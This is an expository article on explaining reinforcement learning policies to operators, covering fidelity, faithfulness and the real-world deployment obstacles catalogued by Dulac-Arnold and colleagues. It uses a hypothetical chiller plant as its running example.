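# Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies in Real-World Deployment, and the Challenges Identified by Dulac-Arnold and Colleagues

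## What is a learned policy, and what would it mean to explain one?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes. Engineers have tried such policies on robots, recommender systems and the cooling plants of large buildings. The operators who run or supervise these systems, and can step in, usually have no training in machine learning and often cannot tell why a policy acts as it does. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain the policy's actions to them. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists the need for policies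 that can be explained to operators among nine obstacles to using RL in real systems.

### The control problem

A hypothetical plant chills water for a large building using two refrigeration machines, called chillers. On a warm afternoon, one chiller is running and demand for cooling is climbing. The controller must either start the second chiller or keep running only the first.

RL researchers write such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. The states are the situations the plant can be in, described here by the cooling load, the outdoor temperature, the temperature of the chilled water, the electricity price, and which chillers are on. The actions are the things the controller can do. The transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward is a number for the immediate result, which in this plant is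 the negative of the combined cost of electricity, wear on the machines, and letting the water get too warm. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that control engineers call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, and use costs in place of rewards.

Real cooling problems are much like the invented one. The commercial controller in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses roughly fifty observations of plant, weather and load, and its reward is minus the energy used over five minutes. The chiller scheduler in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) also observes a prediction of the building's cooling load, and its reward discourages frequent switching. In *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC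 supervisory control?*, Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026) trained a policy on a simulated plant with two 781 kW chillers. The policy learned to start the second chiller at a load of about 720 kW, close to what engineers already do.

The Markov assumption is that the current state and action contain everything that helps to predict the next state. Sensors seldom measure all of this. For instance, scale inside a chiller's tubes may not show up on any display. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues treat the observed state as the full state in most of their simulated tasks, because policies work well enough there without the missing information. The missing information matters more for explanation, since a policy can only respond to what it observes. If the scale is the real cause of the trouble, an accurate explanation of the policy's choice can include it only through the readings it affects.

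### Return, Q-value and probability

Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives fifteen steps from now counts as 0.86, in Murphy's example. The policy plans over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. At one decision every five minutes, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of about eight hours, and γ = 0.95 gives less than two. A plant with γ = 0.95 would hardly prepare in the morning for an expensive afternoon, and if an operator asked why, the discount factor would be much of the answer.

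The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the expected return if the controller takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. In the invented plant, starting the second chiller has a Q-value of −45 and staying on one chiller has a Q-value of −55. Both are negative because every reward is a cost with a minus sign. Starting the second chiller is better by 10, even though it costs more in the first few minutes, because the Q-value also includes the later hours.

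The −55 is the value of running on one chiller for one more step and then following the policy again, which will probably start the second machine at that point. It is not the value of running on one chiller all afternoon. So the gap of 10 measures how much worse it is to wait one step. Both numbers are estimates learned from experience, and they may be wrong.

The policy gives "start" a probability of 0.9. It is a stochastic policy, which assigns a probability to each action and draws one, whereas a deterministic policy outputs a single action for each state. The Boltzmann rule, a common way to turn values into probabilities, makes each probability proportional to exp(value/τ), where the "temperature" τ controls how random the choice is. A gap of 10 between the two Q-values gives "start" a probability of 0.9 when τ is about 4.6. The same gap gives more than 0.9999 when τ = 1 and only 0.62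 when τ = 20. The 0.9 therefore means that the policy would start the second chiller nine times out of ten in this state, not that starting it has a 90% chance of being right.

### How a network comes to hold a policy

For a very small problem, a table with one row per state would do. But with fifty readings, each divided into only ten levels, the table would need 10⁵⁰ rows. Deep RL replaces the table with a neural network, which takes the readings as numbers, passes them through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and outputs a number for each action. The weights start out arbitrary. In value-based training, the outputs are Q-values. After every step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. The policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. Policy-gradient training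 adjusts the action probabilities directly, shifting the weights in a direction that raises the expected return. Actor-critic methods, such as the one Zhao and colleagues used, train a policy network and a value network side by side.

After enough training steps the network controls the plant, but no single weight represents the rule "start the second chiller at 720 kW", even if that rule summarises its behaviour well. The explanations available also depend on which networks were trained. A pure policy-gradient method learns no Q-values, so someone would have to estimate them before an explanation could compare −45 with −55.

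### What there is to explain

"Explain the policy" can mean several things. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the explanation target, which is what needs explaining, and the explanation source, which is the information that explains it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) similarly sorts more than 250 papers by what a method explains and how, and it distinguishes three targets.

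| Target | A question at the cooling plant | How the surveyed methods answer | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Why start the second chiller now? | By the inputs that mattered, or by the outcomes to expect | 90 |
| One sequence of actions | Why did the chiller start and stop four times last night? | By comparison with another sequence, by the steps that mattered most, or by a readable description of the problem | 13 |
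| The whole policy | When does this controller use two chillers? | By a readable policy, a summary of behaviour, a readable description of the problem, or visual tools | 176 |

An explanation of one action is local, and an explanation of the whole policy is global. A good local explanation can be useless as a global one. For example, "The load had reached 900 kW" may be the true reason for this afternoon's start, but you can't predict from it what the controller will do at 700 kW tomorrow. An explanation's format also doesn't determine what it explains. Saulières classifies a set of short recordings of the controller at work as an explanation of the whole policy, although it looks like an explanation of sequences, because it is meant to show viewers how the policy behaves in general.

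Only 13 works deal with sequences. Saulières suspects this reflects the influence of research on classifiers, which make one decision at a time and so have no sequences to explain. The gap is awkward for an operator, because an alarm log records sequences.

Rachum and colleagues argue that even the full list of targets omits patterns that recur over many episodes. They imagine a music service that plays the same song in response to 10% of all requests. No single choice of that song needs explaining, and an account of the entire policy would hide the fault among everything the service does properly. They therefore define a behaviour as any function that assigns a number to a policy. For the chillers, it could be the average probability of starting the second machine when the load is below 500 kW. The operator would then ask why that number is high. Rachum and colleagues propose this as a way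 to pose the question and have not built a method that answers it.

The field has no agreed taxonomy, as Saulières acknowledges, and the competing ones differ in substance. Rachum and colleagues pool three surveys and arrive at five targets of explanation, adding the policy's objective and the history of its training. *SPOTting the Future* (2026) divides methods by whether they work at the level of input features, states, training data or models. A method by Bica and colleagues expresses the reward as a weighted sum of readable features. Rachum and colleagues classify it as an explanation of the objective, while Saulières classifies it as an explanation of the policy. Counts of work on "policy explanation" therefore depend a good deal on the taxonomy used. Saulières's scheme has the advantage of starting from the question someone wants answered.

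### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

The classification also separates explanations by how they are obtained. An interpretable policy has a form that a person can read, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a brief program. Researchers call this intrinsic explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes after training, from a separate method applied to a policy too complex to read. *TREX* (2026) gives the same two definitions. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reserves "interpretability" for the intrinsic kind and "explainability" for the post-hoc kind, whereas *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses the two words interchangeably.

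A policy expressed in a readable form, such as a decision tree, can still be too large for a person to follow. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) have about 1,800 internal nodes at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. A computer can check a tree of that size, but an operator on shift cannot. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it.

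A surrogate policy, which is a simpler, readable policy trained to imitate an opaque one, falls between the two approaches. Qian and colleagues run a trained network through 1,000 episodes of a task, record each state and the action the network took, and fit a decision tree or a regression to the record. The tree is an interpretable policy if engineers use it to replace the network. If the network stays in control, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and is useful only to the extent that it behaves like the network.

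### Fidelity

The usual measure of that resemblance is fidelity. For a surrogate that picks from a list of actions, fidelity is the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the original, preferably measured on states not used to fit the surrogate. The tree-distillation study held out 20,000 state-action pairs for this. For continuous actions, such as a temperature set point, researchers instead measure the average squared difference between the two policies' actions.

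A high fidelity score can be misleading. Suppose the invented policy starts the second chiller in 50 of 1,000 recorded decisions. A surrogate that never starts it has a fidelity of 95%, but it is wrong in every case an operator would ask about. Small disagreements can also add up, because each action changes the next state. The experiments in *ORCAID* (2026), which fit rule-based surrogates to continuous controllers, show that a surrogate with a lower error does not always perform better, because slight deviations compound until the two policies are in different situations.

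A deeper difficulty is that a surrogate can choose the same actions as the policy for different reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that fidelity rests on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. On working days, the cooling load in an office building follows the clock. A surrogate that starts the second chiller at two in the afternoon may therefore agree almost perfectly with a network that responds to the load, until a public holiday changes the load pattern.

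Many explanations don't choose actions, so there are no actions to compare with the policy's. When the explanation is a list of important inputs, the common substitute, described in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to remove the inputs it marks as critical and measure how much worse the policy performs. A large drop counts in the explanation's favour. Summaries that group states into clusters typically lack any formal check on how closely they reflect the policy's decisions, according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026).

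Fidelity measures how well an explanation matches the policy, which may itself misrepresent the plant. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied networks that predict numbers and found surrogates that matched a network closely yet predicted the real data worse than a simple linear model trained directly on that data. The distinction between policy and plant also matters when the policy works well. In one simulation by Zhao and colleagues, the policy learned to lower the temperature of the chilled water as the load rose. A plot of temperature against load describes that policy accurately but doesn't show why it saves energy. It does so because warmer water needs more flow, and pump power grows with roughly the cube of the flow. The policy had no information about the pumps or the cooling coil, so an engineer has to supply that reason from knowledge of the plant.

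### True, or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output, from its plausibility, how convincing people find it. Measuring fidelity is one way to test faithfulness. Asking people whether they like an explanation tests only plausibility, and so does measuring whether it helps them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

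In a control room, the risk grows when the explanation is fluent text. Qian and colleagues use a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe their surrogates in plain English. The surrogate approximates the policy network, and the text paraphrases the surrogate. A fidelity score measures how closely the surrogate matches the policy, but not how accurately the text describes the surrogate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the general point about language models that a coherent and persuasive explanation can fail to capture the computation that led to the output.

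An explanation short enough to use can't be perfectly faithful, because it leaves something out and will always disagree with the policy in some state. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness measured by degree, and separately for different regions of the input. At the cooling plant, a surrogate might match the network in every state below 500 kW or above 900 kW but do little better than chance between 500 and 900 kW, the range where the decision to start the second chiller is made.

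## Which obstacles did Dulac-Arnold and colleagues find between reinforcement learning and real systems?

The earlier examples assume a chiller policy that already works, but on a real plant most of the difficulty lies in getting that far. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019), a short paper from Google Brain and DeepMind presented at a workshop on real-life RL, describes the obstacles. It argues that the field had made its progress in simulated worlds, where data is unlimited and mistakes do no harm, while many real systems, such as the cooling plant of a data centre, are too complex to simulate well. The three researchers then ran a larger study with four more colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2021, under the title *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold,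 Levine and colleagues, 2021).

Both papers list the same nine obstacles but number them differently, so it is safer to refer to them by name. They are limited data from the real system, training from old logs, delays, large numbers of sensors and actions, safety constraints, partial observability, rewards that are vague or combine several goals, the need to compute actions in real time, and operators' wish for explainable policies. The larger study tested the first eight. It left out explainability because, according to Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold (2020) in *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges*, it is abstract and hard to define. Most real systems have at least one of the other eight obstacles, and many have all of them to some degree.

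### Learning from little data

A building has one cooling plant, which runs in real time. With a decision every five minutes, a year of operation yields about 105,000 records. Researchers who train in simulation can run thousands of copies of a task at once, but an engineer at the plant can't. The plant also has no separate training mode, so every exploratory action changes the temperature of someone's office. The controller therefore has to explore cautiously, and its records cover only a small part of what the plant can do.

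To compare algorithms on this point, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues proposed in 2019 to count the data an algorithm needs before its policy is good enough:

J_eff = min |D| such that R(Train(D)) > R_min

Here D is a set of records, Train(D) is the policy the algorithm learns from them, R is that policy's return, and R_min is a threshold. Suppose the owner of the invented plant will accept any policy with a return above −60. An algorithm that learns such a policy from two months of records scores better than one that needs a year, even if the slower one ends up with a better policy. The measure leaves out how badly the plant ran while the algorithm gathered those records, although the same paper requires a controller to perform acceptably throughout learning.

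Most plants already have a controller, and its logs are the obvious place to start. RL researchers call the existing controller, or the human practice that produced the logs, the behaviour policy. Learning from its logs alone, with no chance to try anything, is offline RL. The proposed measure is warm-start performance:

J_start = R(Train(D_B))

where D_B is the data from the behaviour policy. This number often decides whether the owner lets the new controller near the equipment at all. After that, the engineers can work in rounds: run the new policy for a while, add its logs to the old ones, and train again.

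A typical failure of offline training is to overestimate the value of actions missing from the logs. Suppose the old controller never started the second chiller below 500 kW. In value-based training, the network still outputs a Q-value for starting it at 300 kW, but the logs contain no data to correct that value. If it is too high, the algorithm treats the action as the best option, and the error spreads to the values of earlier states. A controller with access to the plant would eventually try the action and correct the estimate from the result. The remedies that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues survey in the larger study mostly keep the policy close to logged actions, or imitate those actions while favouring the ones that turned out better than expected.

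An owner will also want to know a policy's return before running it on the plant. Estimating this from another controller's logs is called off-policy evaluation. The simplest method is importance sampling, which reweights the logged outcomes. If the new policy starts the second chiller with probability 0.9 in a state where the old controller did so with probability 0.3, that decision counts three times. The weights multiply over a sequence, so ten such decisions in a row get a weight of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and a few logged sequences then dominate the estimate. The estimate therefore becomes less reliable the more the new policy differs from the old one, which is a problem because the owner wants a policy that acts differently. Many conventional controllers also follow fixed rules that never take some actions, so the logs contain no examples of those actions to reweight. Other methods learn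 a model of the plant and test the policy on that, or combine a model with reweighting.

### What the controller observes, and when

The hidden scale in a chiller's tubes is a typical case of partial observability. The controller receives an observation x with probability O(x | s) instead of the state s. The missing information can look like a change over time, as when a pump wears out and the same action slowly gives worse results. It can also look like randomness, as when two supposedly identical machines respond differently to the same command. For this reason Dulac-Arnold and colleagues treat partial observability, change over time and randomness as one obstacle. The usual remedy is to give the policy a memory, either by adding recent readings to its input or by using a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step.

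To measure how well a policy copes, they suggest running it on K altered versions of the system and taking either the average return or the worst one:

J_robust(π) = (1/K) Σₚ Eₚ[G]

J_worst(π) = minₚ Eₚ[G]

where Eₚ[G] is the expected return on version p. The choice can reverse a ranking. Say that two policies each run the invented plant with clean tubes, light scale and heavy scale. The first gets returns of −50, −52 and −90, and the second gets −62, −64 and −69. The first has the better average, −64 against −65, but the second has by far the better worst case. An owner who can't inspect the tubes might well prefer the second. Policies trained for the worst case tend to be too cautious, though, and somebody still has to choose which alterations to test. A policy can score well on both measures and fail on a fault that nobody thought of.

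Delays can affect readings, actions and rewards. Chilled water has to travel through the pipes before sensors in the building respond. If that takes fifteen minutes, the effect of starting the second chiller shows up three decisions later, and a controller that doesn't allow for this may keep adding cooling when enough is already on its way. Adding the last few actions to the policy's input helps because the network can then learn the lag. Delayed rewards are a different problem, because the algorithm has to work out which earlier decision led to the reward. For example, a utility that charges for the month's peak demand may send the bill weeks after the afternoon that caused it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues propose testing all three kinds of delay by adding artificial delays to a task and measuring how the return falls as they grow.

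A slow computer also delays a controller's actions. A recommender system must respond within milliseconds, while a building controller has minutes. The larger study separates latency, the time needed to compute an action, from throughput, the number of actions the computer can deliver in a given time. It imitates poor latency by delaying actions and poor throughput by repeating each action for several steps. A neural network can easily choose between chillers in five minutes, so this obstacle matters little at a cooling plant unless the controller plans by simulating many possible futures. However, real time still limits data collection there, because nobody can run the building faster than the clock.

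The number of readings and possible actions also matters, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that how closely the actions are related matters too. Millions of related actions can be easier to learn than a few hundred unrelated ones. For example, a chilled-water set point of 6.1 °C has nearly the same effect as one of 6.0 °C, so experience with one carries over to the other. If the actions are unrelated, the algorithm must try each one often enough to learn its value. The researchers therefore propose evaluating policies along two dimensions, the number of actions and how closely they are related.

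### What the owner wants

Safety constraints are limits that the controller should never, or almost never, break. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues express them as a constrained Markov decision process:

maximise R(π) subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ Vₖ, for k = 1, …, K

Each Cₖ is an accumulated total that must stay within its limit, Vₖ. In the invented plant, C₁ could be the minutes per day that the chilled water spends above 9 °C, with a limit of ten, and C₂ the number of chiller starts per day, with a limit of six. This differs from subtracting a penalty from the reward, because a large enough saving on electricity can outweigh a penalty but cannot justify violating a constraint. Where small violations are tolerable, a variant called a budgeted process provides a policy for every level of the limit, so the owner can see what would be gained by allowing more violations and choose a level.

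Dulac-Arnold and colleagues count violations separately for each constraint. A single total would treat twenty slightly warm readings the same as twenty extra compressor starts, although the warmth annoys tenants and the extra starts wear out a machine. They also want these counts tracked during training, because some algorithms learn to respect the limits only after breaking them many times, which may be fine in a simulator but not on a live plant.

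Constraints are hard to learn from logs because a well-run plant rarely breaks its limits, so the records contain few examples of violations. Some limits are not documented at all because the operators take them for granted. Many plants have a fallback controller, a conventional controller that takes over when the learned policy goes out of bounds, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues advise against relying on it in their 2019 paper.

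Rewards are difficult for a similar reason: owners often don't know exactly what they want until they see a policy that does something else. If the reward counts only electricity, the policy may save power by switching compressors on and off all day. The owner then discovers that wear matters too, and someone adds it to the reward. The result is usually a weighted sum,

r = α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α_K r_K

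in which the weights α decide how much energy is worth one compressor start. The proposed measure drops the weights and reports the total for each component separately. Two policies with a return of −45 can then turn out to be quite different, one frugal but hard on the machines and the other gentle but expensive.

An average can also hide poor results in individual buildings, and a controller that a company installs in fifty buildings has to work in each of them. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest reporting results separately for each group of users or machines, or using conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst outcomes. For a cooling plant, CVaR could be the average return over the worst 5% of days.

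### How much the obstacles hurt in simulation

For the larger study, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues built the realworldrl-suite, an open-source package that adds these obstacles to simulated control tasks. A researcher can add a delay or a faulty sensor with a few lines of code and set its severity. The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite. The study used four of them: swinging up a pole attached to a cart, and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, so the highest possible score is 1,000.

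They tested two algorithms that were among the strongest of the time and worked differently. Distributed Distributional Deterministic Policy Gradient (D4PG) is an actor-critic method with a deterministic policy and a value network that predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of only the mean. Distributional Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimization (DMPO) trains a stochastic policy by giving more weight to sampled actions with higher estimated values, then fitting the policy network to the reweighted sample. They trained each algorithm for 30,000 episodes on each task, using five random seeds, and reported the mean score over the last 100 episodes.

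At one decision every five minutes, a cooling plant would take about 285 years to complete 30 million steps. The scores therefore measure how well a policy copes with delays or noise after nearly all the experience it could use, not whether it could learn to cope from a year or two of records.

Mild obstacles did little damage when applied one at a time. At the hard settings, D4PG performed poorly with nearly every obstacle in the study's summary charts except extra observations. Delayed rewards and noisy actions hurt it less than the other obstacles did, except on the humanoid. When the controller had to repeat each action for several steps, scores generally fell as the number of repeats rose. The four-legged robot withstood this better than the cart-pole and the two-legged walker, even though it has more readings and more joints to control. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute this to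 stability, since a body on four legs stays up between commands. If they are right, a chilled-water system should tolerate a slow controller fairly well, because it changes slowly and doesn't need to balance.

Tests that combined the challenges gave much worse results. In the easy preset, actions and observations arrive three steps late and rewards ten steps late. Observations and actions are slightly noisy, and each sensor has a 1% chance of freezing or dropping out for a step. A physical property of the body varies within a narrow range, and the policy receives ten additional inputs. The medium and hard presets make these problems more severe and also force the controller to repeat actions.

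| Setting | Algorithm | Cart-pole | Two-legged walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | D4PG | 859.6 | 983.2 | 998.7 | 934.0 |
| No obstacles | DMPO | 859.1 | 977.7 | 998.4 | 788.5 |
| Easy | D4PG | 482.3 | 514.4 | 787.7 | 102.9 |
| Easy | DMPO | 464.1 | 474.4 | 567.5 | 1.3 |
| Medium | D4PG | 175.5 | 75.5 | 268.0 | 1.3 |
| Medium | DMPO | 155.6 | 64.6 | 180.3 | 1.3 |
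| Hard | D4PG | 108.2 | 59.9 | 280.8 | 1.3 |
| Hard | DMPO | 138.1 | 63.1 | 144.7 | 1.4 |

At the easy setting, D4PG lost 44% of its score on the cart-pole and 89% on the humanoid, although each obstacle alone had left the algorithms close to their best scores. A plausible reason is that one obstacle can interfere with the methods for coping with another. For example, a policy can cope with a delay by predicting the present from older readings, but noise or a frozen sensor makes those predictions less accurate. The presets change everything at once, so the scores don't show which combinations lower performance. Some scores are also imprecise. DMPO's 567.5 on the four-legged robot has a standard deviation of 210.5. D4PG scored slightly higher on that robot at the hard setting than at the medium one, but the difference is well within random variation.

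Dulac-Arnold and colleagues caption these results as including all the challenges, but the presets omit safety constraints, multiple objectives and limits on training data, all of which a real plant has. On the other hand, neither algorithm was designed for these conditions. The scores are a baseline from 2018 methods, and we can infer little from them about what a current algorithm would score.

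In a separate experiment, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained policies from logs. To imitate a mediocre existing controller, they saved DMPO policies at about 75% of their final performance and recorded their behavior. Critic Regularized Regression, an offline algorithm that imitates logged actions when it estimates them to be better than average, performed decently on the walker and the four-legged robot but failed on the cart-pole and the humanoid. D4PG learned nothing useful from the same logs on any task. Five times as much data made little difference, which suggests that the quantity of logs wasn't the main limit, at least in this range. With logs from the easy preset, training gave a usable result only on the four-legged robot. The humanoid had to be left out because DMPO had never learned to walk well enough to produce useful logs.

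### From simulated bodies to real plants

Simulation lets researchers change one thing at a time and repeat a test exactly, which is impossible in a real plant. That made it the right tool for finding out that mild obstacles can do serious harm when combined. But researchers choose the delays they simulate, and a real plant also has lags and faults that nobody has listed. Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold expected further difficulties in moving from simulation to real applications, and offered the suite as a way to close the more basic gaps first.

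Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Gym4ReaL*, object that such suites imitate some features of real problems without addressing the problems themselves. They instead simulate actual applications, including a dam, a lift, a small electricity grid and a city's water supply, partly with real data. On the dam, a policy trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, beat four simple rules over thirteen simulated years. On the electricity grid, PPO earned more than the rules did, but its results varied widely. However, the rules were weak baselines. On the dam, for example, one released water at random and another always released the maximum. These tests are also still simulations, so they can't show how a policy would perform on the real dam.

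In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) analysed a deployment at the ETA Research Factory, a testbed where engineers can run industrial equipment under controlled conditions. The reinforcement learning policy controls a heating network with two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity, a boiler, and a storage tank. It trained with PPO in a detailed simulator that the engineers had calibrated against the plant, then took over from the usual rule-based controller on the real equipment.

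| Measure | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, real plant | RL, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh, lower is better) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K, lower is better) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%, higher is better) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average running time of the heat-and-power units (hours, higher is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
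| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh, lower is better) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the policy beat the rule-based controller on everything except running time, a proxy for wear. On the real plant, it kept only a small lead on emissions. The real comparison lasted three days and the two controllers started from different tank temperatures, so the small differences in cost mean little. The policy's temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss because it was three times as large as the rule-based controller's. In a two-day check, the simulator had matched the plant's total electricity use within 6% and its gas use within 5%. But a simulator can match these totals even when its temperatures at particular moments are wrong. Several of the calibrated settings had also ended up at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests that something in the model didn't fit.

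The deployment also shows how the obstacles interact. In both settings the policy constantly switched the storage tank between charging and discharging, and never ran the second heat-and-power unit. This kept the network stable but ignored changes in the price of electricity, which were the main opportunity to save money. Because the policy had behaved the same way in simulation, the gap between simulator and plant can't be the cause. Lademann and colleagues blame three things: the policy received no forecasts, the reward weights and the delay before savings arrived gave it little reason to plan, and the discount factor gave too little weight to the future. The controller acts every 180 seconds, or 480 times a day, so by the horizon formula from the previous section, its discount factor would have to be about 0.998 for the horizon to cover one daily cycle of prices. With a factor of 0.99,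 the horizon would be only five hours.

Transfer from a simulator can go better than this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes a policy that was trained entirely in a simulated copy of a house and then ran the heating in the real one with no further training. The water temperature stayed fairly steady at around 34 °C, and the valves adapted to each room. Some rooms still went above the comfort range when the sun warmed them, even with their heating valves closed.

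### Earlier and later lists

*TEXPLORE* (Hester and Stone, 2012) listed four requirements for an RL algorithm to learn on a robot. It must learn from very few samples, handle continuous states, cope with delays in sensors and actuators, and choose actions in real time. Hester later co-wrote both papers on the nine obstacles, which include all four requirements and extend the second to large action spaces.

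The five additions are logs, constraints, partial observability, unclear or conflicting rewards, and explainability. All except partial observability arise mainly because somebody owns the system. A cooling plant has an owner, an existing controller and limits that the operators know by heart. A robot in a research laboratory usually has no previous controller with years of logs, and the people who define its reward also train it.

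Dulac-Arnold and colleagues didn't regard their list of nine challenges as final. The addition they considered most directly was changing state and action spaces. If a plant gains a sensor or a third chiller, for example, the network has the wrong number of inputs or outputs. Ideally the policy would adapt without training from scratch. They also mentioned obstacles outside the algorithms, such as how to divide a fixed computing budget, how to recognise a problem that suits RL, and how to build simple interfaces for people who know little about it. In the same year, the organisers of a NeurIPS workshop, *The Challenges of Real World Reinforcement Learning*, invited participants to say which of the nine to prioritise or drop, and what to add.

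Later work puts more emphasis on changes in the system being controlled. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey that draws on systems that interact with people, names only two central challenges. One is having too little exploration data to learn about each individual from scratch. The other is that the setting changes so much between deployments that engineers have to redesign the algorithm and deploy it again. Lademann and colleagues report a similar problem in factories, where new equipment or a new electricity tariff can mean updating the simulator, retraining the policy and searching again for good training settings. None of the 2020 experiments measured this extra work, because each simulated body kept the same sensors and joints throughout.

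### What has eased since 2020

The problem of limited data has eased most for robot arms. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports near-perfect success on various assembly and handling tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the real robot. *RL-100* (2025) describes a system that succeeded in every trial on eight robot tasks and then worked for seven hours in a shopping mall without retraining. It learned mostly from repeated offline updates, with a small amount of live practice at the end. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports a method that cut average training time over five tasks from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes.

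This efficiency comes partly from human help. The 2026 method starts from 20 demonstrations per task, and a person steps in when the robot makes a mistake. The tasks are also short and repeatable. A robot arm can try to insert a plug many times in an hour, and a failed attempt usually does little harm. A cooling plant has only one afternoon a day to learn from, and the weather varies from day to day. The robot results show that RL can learn from far fewer attempts than the 30,000 episodes of 2020 when a person can demonstrate the task and correct mistakes, but these results don't carry over directly to a building.

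For plants, the more relevant progress is in learning from logged data, or offline RL. In 2020, this method often failed on a simulated cart-pole, and *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) still listed offline data among the main difficulties in its live trials. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied offline RL to a working data centre. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, they saved 14–21% of the cooling system's energy and recorded no violation of its safety or operating limits.

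That result is also relevant to constraints, although 2,000 hours is less than three months. If violations happened independently and at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate of about one every 670 hours. An owner who can tolerate only one violation a year would need a much longer trial, or a reason to believe that the controller's design makes violations impossible.

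Delays remain an active problem in factories. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching through Execution Semantics* (2026) studies policies that assign jobs to machines while status reports arrive late and out of step with one another. It adds a software layer between the policy and the factory to handle stale information and actions that the machines can't accept. The layer reduced invalid assignments. It also made jobs less late, most clearly when the delayed reports still arrived in time to affect the decision. It didn't increase the number of jobs completed, and all the tests were in simulation.

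Real deployments are still a small part of the literature. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reviews RL for connected devices, in areas such as building automation and traffic control, and finds that most of the work has been done only in simulators. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that evidence from deployments in data-centre cooling has not kept up with the growing sophistication of the algorithms.

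## What must an explanation do for the people who run, own and inspect a system?

An engineer who has trained a policy to cope with delays, noise and scarce data still has to persuade the people responsible for the plant to use it. In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues described what those people need in a single paragraph, which they repeated almost word for word in the larger study. They wrote that the humans who own and operate real systems need reassurance about the controller's intentions and insight into its failures. When a policy finds an unexpected way to run a system, people must understand its longer-term aim before they will support it. When it makes an error, someone must be able to trace the error's source. An explanation can meet one of these four demands without meeting the others.

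### Four demands

Before giving the policy control of the hypothetical cooling plant, the owner wants to know that it saves electricity in acceptable ways, and not by letting the water get too warm at weekends when nobody is there to report it. The reward formula answers this only in part, because it shows what training rewarded, but the network may have learned a shortcut that happened to earn the same reward on the training data. An explanation method meets the owner's need if it leads people to trust sound policies more and flawed ones less, not if it merely reassures them.

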